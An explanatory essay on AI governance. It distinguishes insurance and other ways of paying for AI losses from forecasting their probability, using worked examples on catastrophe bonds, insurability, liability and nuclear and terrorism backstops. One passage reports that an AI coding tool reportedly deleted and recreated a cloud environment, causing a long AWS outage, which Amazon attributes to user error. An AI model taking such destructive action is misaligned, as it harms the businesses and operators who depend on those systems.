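# Separating risk transfer from risk forecasting in AI governance proposals

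## Paying for a loss and estimating its probability are different jobs

AI governance is the body of laws, contracts and institutions people use to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. Insurers, economists and legislators have proposed ways to settle in advance who pays if an AI system causes a loss, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers. Governments and companies also want estimates of how likely AI disasters are, because nobody has long records of them. Deciding who pays is a different job from estimating that probability, but the two are easy to confuse because insurers charge more for likelier losses, which can make the price of insurance look like a measure of danger.

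Risk transfer is an arrangement in which someone other than the party causing or suffering a loss agrees in advance to pay for it. It succeeds if the victim gets the money and the payer remains solvent. Risk forecasting means estimating a probability or a distribution of losses. It succeeds if the estimates are calibrated, so that about 2 in 100 of the events given a 2% chance happen. Many proposals also have a third aim, deterrence, which means charging a developer for the risk it creates so that it takes more care. Deterrence succeeds if the developer does so, for instance by testing longer or dropping a dangerous product.

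### One outage at two prices

Suppose an AI system that manages cloud servers has a 2% chance each year of causing an outage, and that the outage would cost the businesses using those servers $100 million. They buy $100 million of cover for one year. (They would probably need several insurers. Specialty policies that explicitly cover AI stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study of a market in which many general insurers are moving to exclude AI.)

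The expected loss is the probability of each outcome times the size of its loss, summed over all outcomes. Here it is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year. The premium, the price of the cover, is normally higher, and the amount above the expected loss is called loading. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, include in the loading a margin for losses that fluctuate around their average, a margin for errors in the estimate, and expenses.

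Suppose one insurer charges 3%, or $3 million, and another charges 12%, or $12 million. If the outage happens, the businesses receive $100 million under either policy, and the transfer has worked as long as the insurer can pay. The 12% buyers paid six times the expected loss and may well resent it, but a firm that would be bankrupted by a $100 million loss can have good reason to pay that much.

A forecaster who published 12% as the probability would be wrong. That forecast implies about 60 outages among 500 comparable systems over one year, when about 10 would occur, so a regulator who relied on it would overstate the danger sixfold. The insurer benefits from the gap between its price and the true odds, because on average it clears $10 million a year before expenses by charging 12%, against $1 million at 3%. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy would earn less by publishing 12%.

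In the converse case, an expert panel publishes an estimate of 2%, which is exactly right, but none of the businesses has cover. The outage comes in the third year. The panel made no mistake, since 2% events do happen. Perhaps a few businesses read the estimate and bought backup servers, but it doesn't compensate any of them, so they still bear the whole $100 million loss.

It also takes much longer to find out whether a forecast was good than whether an insurer paid after an outage. If the yearly probability of an outage is 2%, the chance of ten years without one is 82%, and it is still 28% if the yearly probability is 12%. A long quiet spell on a single rare risk therefore does little to distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. Forecasters need many comparable cases to show that they are calibrated, and for the rarest AI harms there may be none.

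### What a catastrophe bond pays for

A catastrophe bond that covers cloud outages already exists. Investors in such a bond lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Otherwise, they earn a spread, which is an extra yearly return. Because they hand over the money at the start, the buyer of the protection does not have to trust that anyone will be able to pay later.

Hannover Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), uses a bond named Cumulus Re to protect itself against a cloud outage that would produce many claims at once. The 2026 issue provides $35 million of protection for a year, up from $20 million in the previous issue, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). The bond pays out after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified American and European regions. Parametrix,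 an analytics firm, monitors the clouds and calculates whether an outage qualifies.

The notes pay no interest. According to Artemis, a news service covering this market, investors paid $93 for each $100 of face value, and they get the full $100 back if no cloud outage triggers a payout. The $7 difference is the price of a year of outage risk, possibly with some ordinary interest mixed in, and not a 7% probability of a payout. The bond's first two years passed without a payout, but this is weak evidence about the probability, because two such years have a 96% chance if the yearly probability of a payout is 2% and a 77% chance if it is 12%.

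Two other bonds from 2026 show how far price and expected loss can diverge. Artemis reported that Quercian Re, a $150 million issue, had a modelled expected loss of 3.29% a year and a spread of 7%. Dividing the spread by the expected loss gives a multiple of about 2. Artemis also reported a €100 million German flood bond with a modelled expected loss of 0.19% and a spread of 1.95%, a multiple of about 10. The gap between 3% and 12% in the outage example is therefore not unusual. These multiples depend on modelled losses, which could be wrong. Expected loss also differs from the probability of a loss, because investors may lose only part of their money. Quercian Re's modelled chance of any loss was 4.6%. The outage example avoids this difference by making the loss all or nothing.

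Risk transfer also carries basis risk, the chance that a trigger and the actual harm do not coincide. In 2024 Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in Jamaica, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not meet the contractual threshold. Hurricane Melissa met it the following year and Jamaica received the full sum, according to the actuary You in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*. The bond did not cover Jamaica's losses from Beryl, however good the hurricane forecasts behind it were.

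Contracts covering AI losses are harder to word. Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, and people familiar with it told the *Financial Times* that the company's own AI coding tool had decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed user error and called the tool's involvement a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If a contract had paid only for outages "caused by AI", the two sides could have disputed whether this one qualified. A contract that pays for measured downtime avoids that dispute, but it also covers outages in which AI played no part. Estimating the probability of downtime therefore doesn't answer an AI regulator's question, which is how likely AI is to cause an outage.

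### Known odds do not make a risk insurable

Risk transfer can fail even when everyone knows the probability of a loss. If 100 groups of businesses each have a $100 million policy and a 2% chance of an outage each year, the expected loss is $200 million a year. At a price of 3% of coverage, premiums bring in $300 million a year. If the outages are independent, an insurer with $700 million available can pay every claim in all but about one year in a thousand. If all 100 groups depend on one AI model that fails everywhere at once, the probability for each policy and the total expected loss stay the same, but the insurer owes nothing in 98% of years and $10 billion in the other 2%.

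The Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner wrote the standard account of the limits of private insurance. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, wrote that an insurer must be able to guarantee that it meets its obligations "practically with certainty", however many claims arrive in a short time. In 1982 he listed nine criteria for an insurable risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense these to six and apply them to AI, including the case in which many companies rely on the same underlying model.

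| Criterion | What it requires | Failure of a widely shared AI model, as rated by Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss is a matter of chance | Met |
| Assessability | Insurers can estimate probability and severity | Partly met |
| Independence | Losses do not all strike together | Violated |
| Bounded loss | The largest possible loss has a manageable limit | Violated |
| Economic feasibility | Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Violated |
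| No intent or moral hazard | The insured does not cause the loss on purpose or stop taking care | Met |

Only assessability is directly a forecasting problem. A better estimate would help there, and it might lower the premium by shrinking the margin for error, but it would not stop the losses from happening at the same time. Not all AI risks have these problems. Leung and colleagues rate ordinary AI errors, such as a chatbot inventing facts, as meeting all six criteria.

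The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' research body, applied the full list of insurability criteria to generative AI. It found the worst problems in maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (customers know far more than the insurer about how they use AI), though it calls such ratings subjective. A risk is uninsurable if private risk bearers offer no adequate cover for it, whether because the odds are unknown, many losses would happen at once, or the loss exceeds their capital. A forecaster can solve only the first of these problems, by estimating the odds.

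### Making the developer take care

So far the developer of the faulty system has paid nothing. Making it liable for the outage would require it to pay, but it can pay only up to what it owns. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one.

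*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) gives a compact form of the argument. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of harm, h the harm and y the developer's assets. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, but the developer minimises x + p(x)min(y, h) because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose the developer has $40 million in assets, and $600,000 of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of the $100 million outage from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it saves society $1 million in expected harm, but the developer skips it because it saves the developer only $400,000 in expected liability. This result assumes strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays. Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes due care escapes liability.

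Insurance can fix this or make it worse. Suppose the developer must carry $100 million of cover. If the insurer can see the testing and charges exactly the expected loss, testing cuts the premium from $2 million to $1 million, which more than covers its $600,000 cost. If the insurer can't see the testing, the premium stays the same and the developer has no financial reason to test. It would now skip even a $300,000 programme with the same effect, which it would have bought when its own $40 million was at stake. Victims get full compensation in both cases, so the two policies transfer risk equally well and differ only in deterrence.

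The developer is also unlikely to buy this cover voluntarily, because it could never have paid $60 million of the $100 million liability. Shavell therefore gives two reasons for making insurance compulsory: better incentives and compensation for victims. In practice, insurance often provides both. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance "does more than transfer risk", because insurers set standards that customers must meet. CSIS attributes the enforcement of American fire codes largely to this mechanism. That account of the history is fair, but the mechanism depends on insurers being able to check what their customers do. The incentive to take care comes from the discount for doing so. A flat premium of 12% gives the developer no more reason to test than a flat premium of 3%, though it might persuade the developer to leave the business.

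### Three questions for any proposal

Labels are a poor guide here, because people use "insurance" and "market" for arrangements with very different aims. Three questions sort them better.

1. Who loses money if the harm occurs?
2. Who is scored on the number?
3. Where does the number come from?

If the victims bear the loss, no risk has been transferred, however sophisticated the probability estimate. If an insurer, a group of investors or the taxpayer bears it, the risk has been transferred, and the next question is whether they can pay. If the developer bears it, the prospect of paying may deter it, but only up to the value of its assets.

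A forecaster is scored when someone compares their stated probability with what happened, and their pay or reputation depends on the comparison. Losing money in a disaster does not score a forecast in this way. An investor who buys the outage bond on good terms, with the true odds at 2%, still loses everything if the outage happens. Another who bought it believing outages were impossible keeps the full return in a year without one. Results over many bonds would reveal more about the investors' judgment, but they would measure whether the investors were paid enough for the risk, not whether anyone's probability was right.

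The probability estimate may come from a statistical model, a panel of experts, a set of trades or a price that still includes the loading. The source matters because one estimate can pass through several of these. When Hannover Re issued the first Cumulus Re bond, Parametrix (2024) served as both modelling agent and calculation agent, so it both estimated the outage risk and measured the outages. If investors start from such a model and add a margin, their price partly repeats the model's estimate, and a reader who treats that price as independent confirmation of the model counts the same estimate twice.

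## What a price for a rare loss contains besides its probability

An insurer that charges 12% for a 2% risk isn't necessarily greedy or badly informed. Its premium has five parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + risk load + ambiguity load

The last four components make up the loading. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money an insurer keeps ready for claims. The risk load is the margin for fluctuating losses, and it is larger if those losses coincide with other claims. The ambiguity load is the margin for not knowing the odds.

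In practice the last three parts overlap, because an insurer copes with volatile or poorly understood losses mainly by holding more capital. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, build a pricing model on this. Their insurer maximises expected profit but has to keep its chance of ruin below a limit, such as the 0.5% a year in the European Union's Solvency II rules. It charges the expected loss plus the cost of whatever extra capital the new contract forces it to hold. In one version the price is

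P = L + Rσ + AV

where L is the expected loss including administrative costs, σ is the standard deviation of the contract's result, and V measures how far the available models disagree about the average result. The risk load is Rσ, and R grows with the cost of capital, with the strictness of the ruin limit and with the contract's correlation with the insurer's other policies. The ambiguity load is AV. Without the ruin limit both loads would vanish.

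### Why rare, shared losses cost so much more than their odds

The 100 groups of businesses in the earlier example have an expected loss of $200 million a year. Their insurer needs $700 million if their outages are independent and $10 billion if they all share one AI model. Suppose there are no expenses and investors want 10% a year on their capital on top of ordinary interest. Premiums supply part of the money the insurer needs and investors supply the rest, so with independent outages the break-even premium P, in millions of dollars, solves P = 200 + 0.1(700 − P). That gives about $245 million, or 2.5% of the cover.

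With the shared model, P = 200 + 0.1(10,000 − P), so P is about $1.09 billion, or 10.9% of the cover, for the same 2% risk.

Making the shared failure rarer barely lowers the break-even price, because the insurer has to keep the $10 billion ready however seldom it pays out. The price is 10% at a probability of 1% and still 9.2% at 0.1%. Even a twentyfold fall in the probability, from 2% to 0.1%, lowers the price by only about a sixth.

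An insurer could avoid this cost by not holding the money. A ruin limit of 0.5% a year doesn't require any capital for a disaster with a 0.1% chance, so the insurer could sell cover at 0.1%. That price would match the disaster's probability, but if the disaster came, the insurer would go bankrupt and policyholders would get almost nothing.

Disagreement among experts can bring the capital requirement back. Suppose everyone agrees that the shared failure has a 0.4% chance. That is under the limit, so the price can be 0.4%. If instead two equally credible models put the chance at 0.1% and 0.7%, the average is still 0.4%, but the higher estimate exceeds the limit. Walker and Dietz's insurer has to satisfy the limit under every model, so it must now hold the full $10 billion and charge about 9.5%. Disagreement alone has raised the price more than twentyfold, with no change in expected loss. This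 is an extreme case, because real insurers can spread the cost over other policies and competition may reduce the charge above expected loss.

Investors in catastrophe bonds charge for similar things. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, describe the spread as a constant plus a multiple of the modelled expected loss. They interpret the constant as the return investors require on capital, and conjecture that the multiplier reflects investors' demand for payment for uncertainty about the modelled loss itself.

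The risk load also depends on who holds the bonds. Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, found that a single factor, based on how much specialist funds value a dollar when disasters strike, explained 71% of the variation in catastrophe bonds' expected returns. Hurricane losses are small relative to the world's wealth, so investors with money spread across the whole economy would require little extra return to bear them, while a fund that owns only catastrophe bonds requires a lot. Tomunen also found that the extra return shrank after the 2008 financial crisis, as pension funds and other institutions brought in new money. The price of protection can therefore fall substantially even if hurricanes become no less likely or damaging.

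### What insurers charge for not knowing the odds

The ambiguity load is hard to measure from real premiums because real contracts never differ only in how well people know the odds, so researchers have asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks.

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) mailed questionnaires to 1,165 North American actuaries and got usable answers from about 40%. The actuaries priced a one-year warranty on a computer component that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others got the same number as their "best estimate", but were told that the experts disagreed and not to be at all confident in it. Hogarth and Kunreuther also varied the probability, the number of computers, and whether the components failed independently or all together.

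If all the components fail together, the warranty is effectively one big bet. Under standard expected utility theory, only the average probability of failure then matters, and doubt about it shouldn't change the price. The actuaries still charged much more when the probability was in doubt. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives their median prices for 100,000 computers. The table below converts these to price-implied probabilities, calculated as if the prices contained no loading.

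| Best estimate of breakdown | Independent, odds known | Independent, odds disputed | All fail together, odds known | All fail together, odds disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 2% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

The jump from 1% to 11% is large, but only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each combination, and the averages are less extreme. In that same cell, the average ratio of expected loss to price was 0.20, which corresponds to charging five times the expected loss. The ratio was 0.40 when the warranty covered 10,000 computers. Six actuaries refused to insure, five of whom had the version with disputed odds and simultaneous failures. In a follow-up, another actuary considered a risk of that kind with a best estimate of 10%, and leaned towards refusing it or charging "near 100 cents to the dollar".

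Underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, behaved in much the same way. A survey by Kunreuther and colleagues drew 171 questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. In one scenario, a storage tank had a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, for an expected loss of $10,000. The underwriters were to leave out expenses and profit, yet they asked for an average of $17,500 even when the odds and the cost were certain. When the odds were disputed, they asked for $27,000, 54% more. When the cost was uncertain as well, they asked for $32,300.

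A third survey went to reinsurance underwriters, only 9% of whom replied. For a defective batch of products with a 0.5% chance of causing a loss, disputed odds raised the price by about 70%. In interviews, the reinsurers said they would usually quote a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to decline at any price if they suspected that "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". The risks that insurers understand least may therefore have no price, so a study of prices alone would miss them.

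Insurers often set the ambiguity load by rule of thumb. One of Hogarth and Kunreuther's actuaries took an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may then add a second margin without realising that the actuary has already included one. To subtract the ambiguity load, an outsider would have to know about both adjustments.

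A later experiment by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared the effects of imprecise and conflicting risk estimates on premiums. They asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States to set the lowest one-year premium, before expenses, for covering 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire. Damage to a home would cost $100,000. In the baseline, two modelling firms both put the yearly chance of damage at 1%. In the imprecise version, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in the conflicting version, one said 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, premiums were 25% higher than the baseline with imprecise estimates and 30% higher with conflicting ones. The difference between the two was not statistically significant overall, and for house fires, premiums were lower with conflicting estimates than with imprecise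 ones.

The headline result can overstate aversion to ambiguity because its 1% baseline is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, while their ordinary average is 1.25%. An insurer that averaged the two numbers would charge 25% more even if it were indifferent to ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues ran a separate test that subtracts the average expected loss, and they still found a significant extra charge. However, their accepted manuscript gives that average as $1,125, when it should be $1,250. If they used the printed figure, the test overstated the extra charge. Median premiums rose by 50% or more, which averaging alone can't explain, so some aversion to ambiguity probably remains. The older surveys are better evidence for it because they fixed the best estimate directly.

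All of these prices are answers to questionnaires, so nobody had to win a customer with them. A competitive market might produce smaller loads, but insurers would still need capital. The choice of seller seems to have mattered a great deal for real storage tanks. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that state funds charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged for similar risks.

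### Turning a price back into a probability

Even with no expenses and known odds, the price of disaster cover would usually differ from the probability of the disaster, because people value an extra dollar more when they are poor. QuantEcon's *Misspecified recovery*, an online economics lecture, starts from the standard formula, in which the price of a dollar in some future state is the probability of that state times a discount factor that is larger for states in which people need money more.

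Suppose there are only two states, a bad one with probability p and a good one with probability 1 − p, and that a dollar in the bad state is worth k times as much as a dollar in the good state. The price of $1 payable only in the bad state is then proportional to pk, and the price of $1 payable only in the good state is proportional to 1 − p. Someone who buys both has a certain dollar. Dividing the first price by the price of a certain dollar removes interest and gives the normalised price q:

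q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Economists call q a risk-neutral probability, which is an unfortunate name because it equals the real probability only when k = 1. Solving for p gives

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

A price of 5% therefore means a probability of 5% if k = 1, about 1.7% if k = 3 and about 0.5% if k = 10.

These values of k are plausible. In a common model of preferences, k equals the ratio of consumption in the bad state to consumption in the good state, raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. QuantEcon's first example uses a γ of 5. Then a disaster that cuts consumption by 20% gives a k of about 3, and a 37% cut gives about 10. With a γ of 10, which the lecture uses in other examples, the 20% cut gives a k of about 9. So two analysts who agree on the price and the damage, but not on γ, can infer probabilities that differ by a factor of three.

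k can also be less than 1. If an AI accident were most likely during an AI boom that had made the sellers of cover rich, they would value a dollar less in the bad state than in the good one. With k at 0.5, a price of 5% corresponds to a probability of 9.5%. The usual assumption that insurance prices overstate the danger is therefore only a tendency.

### Extinction has a price of zero

A worse disaster normally means a higher k, as long as somebody survives to spend the money. If nobody does, a dollar in the bad state is worth nothing, so k = 0 and q = 0 for every p below 1.

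Nobody has a financial reason to buy a policy that pays out after human extinction, and anyone could profitably sell one for a cent because nobody would be left to make a claim. The policy's price would therefore be close to zero whether the probability of extinction were one in a billion or one in three.

The same problem affects contracts that cover extinction together with lesser disasters. Suppose a contract pays after any AI catastrophe, k is 10, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that people survive. If extinction is impossible, the normalised price is 9.2%. Adding a 5% chance of extinction raises the total probability of catastrophe from 1% to 6%, but raises the price only to 9.6%. The price rises only because the good state becomes less likely, since the payout after extinction adds nothing.

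### What a payment cap hides

Insurance policies nearly always have a limit, and losses above it don't affect the payout. For example, a policy that pays at most $500 million might cover two mutually exclusive disasters. One would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance. The other would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance.

| | Expected payout | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original odds | $5.5 million | $1.01 billion |
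| Trillion-dollar disaster twice as likely | $6 million | $2.01 billion |
| Billion-dollar disaster at 1.1% instead of 1% | $6 million | $1.011 billion |

Doubling the chance of the larger disaster nearly doubles society's expected loss but raises the expected payout by only 9%. A tiny increase in the chance of the smaller disaster raises the expected payout by the same amount. Someone who saw only the policy's price could not tell which change had happened.

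Capital costs make the signal even harder to detect. If investors again want a 10% return on the money behind the policy, the break-even premium rises from about $50.5 million to $50.9 million, an increase of less than 1% that an insurer might well round away. A developer's limited assets also act as a cap, so the price of its liability insurance can leave out most of the harm it might cause.

In principle, an observer could recover the hidden part by comparing several layers of cover, such as one that pays for losses between $500 million and $1 billion and another that pays for losses above that. This works only up to the largest losses that someone is willing to cover. It also needs consistent estimates for each layer, and Hardy and Yang, in *CAT Bond*, found that these can be poor even for familiar disasters. They examined 17 bonds covering California earthquakes and calculated a number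 for how quickly large losses become rarer, using the expected loss and the quoted chances of a first loss and a total loss. A positive number means a heavy tail of extreme losses, and a negative one means that losses have an upper bound. The bonds covered very similar risks, so the numbers should have been close together, but they ranged from −21.6 to 4.25. Hardy and Yang also point out that a bond's sponsor has little reason to correct an expected loss that is too low, because a higher figure would make its protection more expensive.

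### Ross's recovery theorem

So far an outsider has had to guess k. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, argued that market prices can be enough to calculate it. Economists can use stock option prices to derive the price of a dollar paid only if a particular future state occurs. Ross's theorem separates these prices into the market's forecast and its aversion to risk, and he wrote that the results include the "probability of a catastrophe". If this worked for rare disasters, it would remove much of the difficulty of inferring their probabilities from prices.

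A single price can't determine both p and k, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Ross uses the prices of moving from each state to every state, including the same one, which gives n² prices for n states. The probabilities account for n(n − 1) unknowns, since the probabilities of all moves from any one state, including staying there, must add up to 1. Ross then assumes that the discount factor for a move depends only on a constant for impatience and on how much people value a dollar in the starting and ending states. This adds n unknowns, for a total of n². The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about positive matrices, guarantees a unique solution.

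A two-state example shows where the information comes from. Suppose a crisis follows 2% of calm years, each crisis year has a 50% chance of leading to another, and people value a dollar three times as much in a crisis. The first two rows below show the prices if we ignore impatience.

| When the buyer buys | Price of $1 next year if calm | Price of $1 next year if in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| In a calm year | 98 cents | 6 cents |
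| In a crisis that people fully recover from | 16.7 cents | 50 cents |
| In a crisis that leaves people permanently poorer | 50 cents | 50 cents |

The 6-cent price could reflect a 2% chance of a crisis with k at 3, or a 6% chance with k at 1. During a crisis, a dollar to be paid if calm returns has a 50% chance of paying out but costs only 16.7 cents, because people will value it a third as much once they have recovered. Ross's method uses this second price to distinguish the two cases, and correctly returns a crisis probability of 2%.

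Now suppose people never regain what they lose in a crisis. A dollar is then worth as much to them after the crisis as during it, so the third row replaces the second. The true probability is still 2%, but Ross's method gives 5.4%. The uncorrected normalised price is 5.8%, so the method removes hardly any of the payment for risk.

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016), in *Misspecified Recovery*, made this objection in general form, showing that the discount factor can contain a permanent component, which Ross's assumption rules out. If it does, his method leaves that component inside the recovered probabilities. They argued that evidence from asset prices points to a substantial gap between those probabilities and the real ones, and that ignoring the gap could badly distort estimates of how much investors dislike risk. QuantEcon works through two causes: permanent shocks to consumption,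 and a type of preference in which people care today about how their long-term prospects might change. In its example of the second, the recovered probabilities make recessions look more likely than they are. More generally, one can change the probabilities, make an offsetting change to the discount factor and get exactly the same prices.

The dispute is about whether Ross's assumption describes real markets, not about his mathematics. For very large disasters, Borovička and his co-authors have the stronger case, because such disasters are likely to leave lasting damage. Ross's method is also hard to apply, because investors in a calm year trade only at the prices in the first row. An analyst has to infer the crisis row from options with different maturities, assuming that the odds of moving between states stay constant over time. For human extinction there is no crisis row to infer, because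 nobody would be left to trade or return to the calm state.

### Three prices for an "uninsurable" risk

People still quote prices for risks that private insurers won't adequately cover. These prices come from a capped portion of the risk, from an asset whose value is correlated with it, or from a small side bet on it.

The Cumulus Re bond covers a capped slice of losses from cloud outages. Investors put up $35 million, so the bond does transfer risk and its price is backed by real money. But the price includes the investors' loads, which they charge on top of the expected loss. It would also be almost the same whether the worst possible outage cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, because investors can lose no more than the $35 million.

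A correlated asset might be a share in an AI company or a long-term government bond. Its owner hasn't agreed to compensate anyone for AI harm, and its price moves for many reasons besides the risk of that harm. Suppose a company's shares fall by 4% after an alarming AI incident. Investors may have added 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out 40% of the company's value, or 5 points to the chance of one that would wipe out 80%. They may also think a disaster is no more likely than before, but value the shares less because they expect stricter regulation.

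A small side bet is typically a prediction market contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens. It needs very little capital, and under some conditions its price is close to the traders' average belief. Small stakes don't make k equal 1, though, because k depends on how rich the traders would be after the event, not on how much they bet. They also provide very little protection. A hospital that bought 1,000 contracts on an AI outage at 5 cents each would spend $50 and, if the outage happened, collect $1,000 towards a loss that might run to millions.

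## Proposals that move the cost of AI harm

Most businesses that use AI already have some insurance against the harm it might do, but their insurers haven't priced that risk. Ordinary liability and cyber policies mostly predate the spread of generative AI, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. The report has contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. Its corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market.

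### What insurers cover now

Many insurers want the option of ending silent coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made three generative AI exclusions available. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes all three. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from the coverage for products and finished work.

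More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April 2026. Approval doesn't commit an insurer to using an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

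Insurance policies that explicitly cover AI are often narrow, and their limits are $50 million or less per customer. Munich Re's policy pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. AXA XL's covers companies that build or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

Developers can't buy much insurance for AI risks either. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and CSIS reports that it is paying from its own balance sheet. Developers limit their exposure by contract instead. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a firm that spends $200,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss can generally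 recover no more than $200,000. Developers make an exception for intellectual property claims against their customers.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insurability is exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some AI claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about chatbot errors and leaked data. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and the proposals below mainly concern losses far larger than $50 million.

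### The two laws that the proposals copy

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, whoever was at fault. The eCFR's *Title 10*, the online text of the federal nuclear rules, caps each reactor's share at $158,026,000 per accident, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. A possible 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance bring the total to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

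Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners owe the remaining $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the victims would wait until the second year for some of the money. Collecting a full $158 million contribution would take seven years.

For large reactors, the law requires only that Congress consider what further compensation to approve above $16.3 billion, and it doesn't specify where the money would come from. CSIS describes a stronger promise, writing that the federal government backs both layers, and Trout and colleagues likewise count the government as the third payer. No accident has led to payments anywhere near $16.3 billion. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments, all from private insurers.

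Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, the government shares losses with insurers instead of waiting for an industry pool to run out. Insurers had begun excluding terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law requires them to offer it again in most commercial property and liability policies, but doesn't set a price or oblige anyone to buy. Under the 2025 terms, given in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), government payments can begin once the industry's losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. Payments by insurers and the government stop when total losses reach $100 billion.

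An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $700 million in claims from a large attack would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. The Treasury must later recover some of its spending through surcharges on commercial policyholders, and may recover more.

The federal terrorism insurance backstop applies only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an event was terrorism, meaning that people committed it to coerce the public or the government. A cyberattack carried out with AI could qualify, but an accidental failure of an AI model could not. Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, reported in December that both houses of Congress had passed an extension of the backstop from the end of 2027 to 2034, which still needed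 the president's signature. An insurance trade association welcomed the extension, saying "we can't insure what we can't know or predict".

### Compulsory insurance for developers

Under compulsory insurance, the developer's insurer pays first, up to the policy limit. The developer pays next from its own assets, and victims bear any remaining loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends this for AI developers, largely for Shavell's reason, that they are partly judgment-proof. The paper adds that a mandate spreads the cost over more policyholders and avoids adverse selection, in which mostly the riskiest firms buy cover.

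*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring only the few frontier AI developers to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophic risks. AI insurance would remain optional for other businesses.

Mandatory private insurance depends more on a probability estimate than the other designs do, because the insurer has to set a premium before any harm occurs. A rough estimate may be enough, since the insurer can add a large loading to the premium, but the insurer may also refuse the risk. If insurers refuse, a mandate would amount to a ban on developing frontier AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* rejects that outcome as "a pyrrhic victory".

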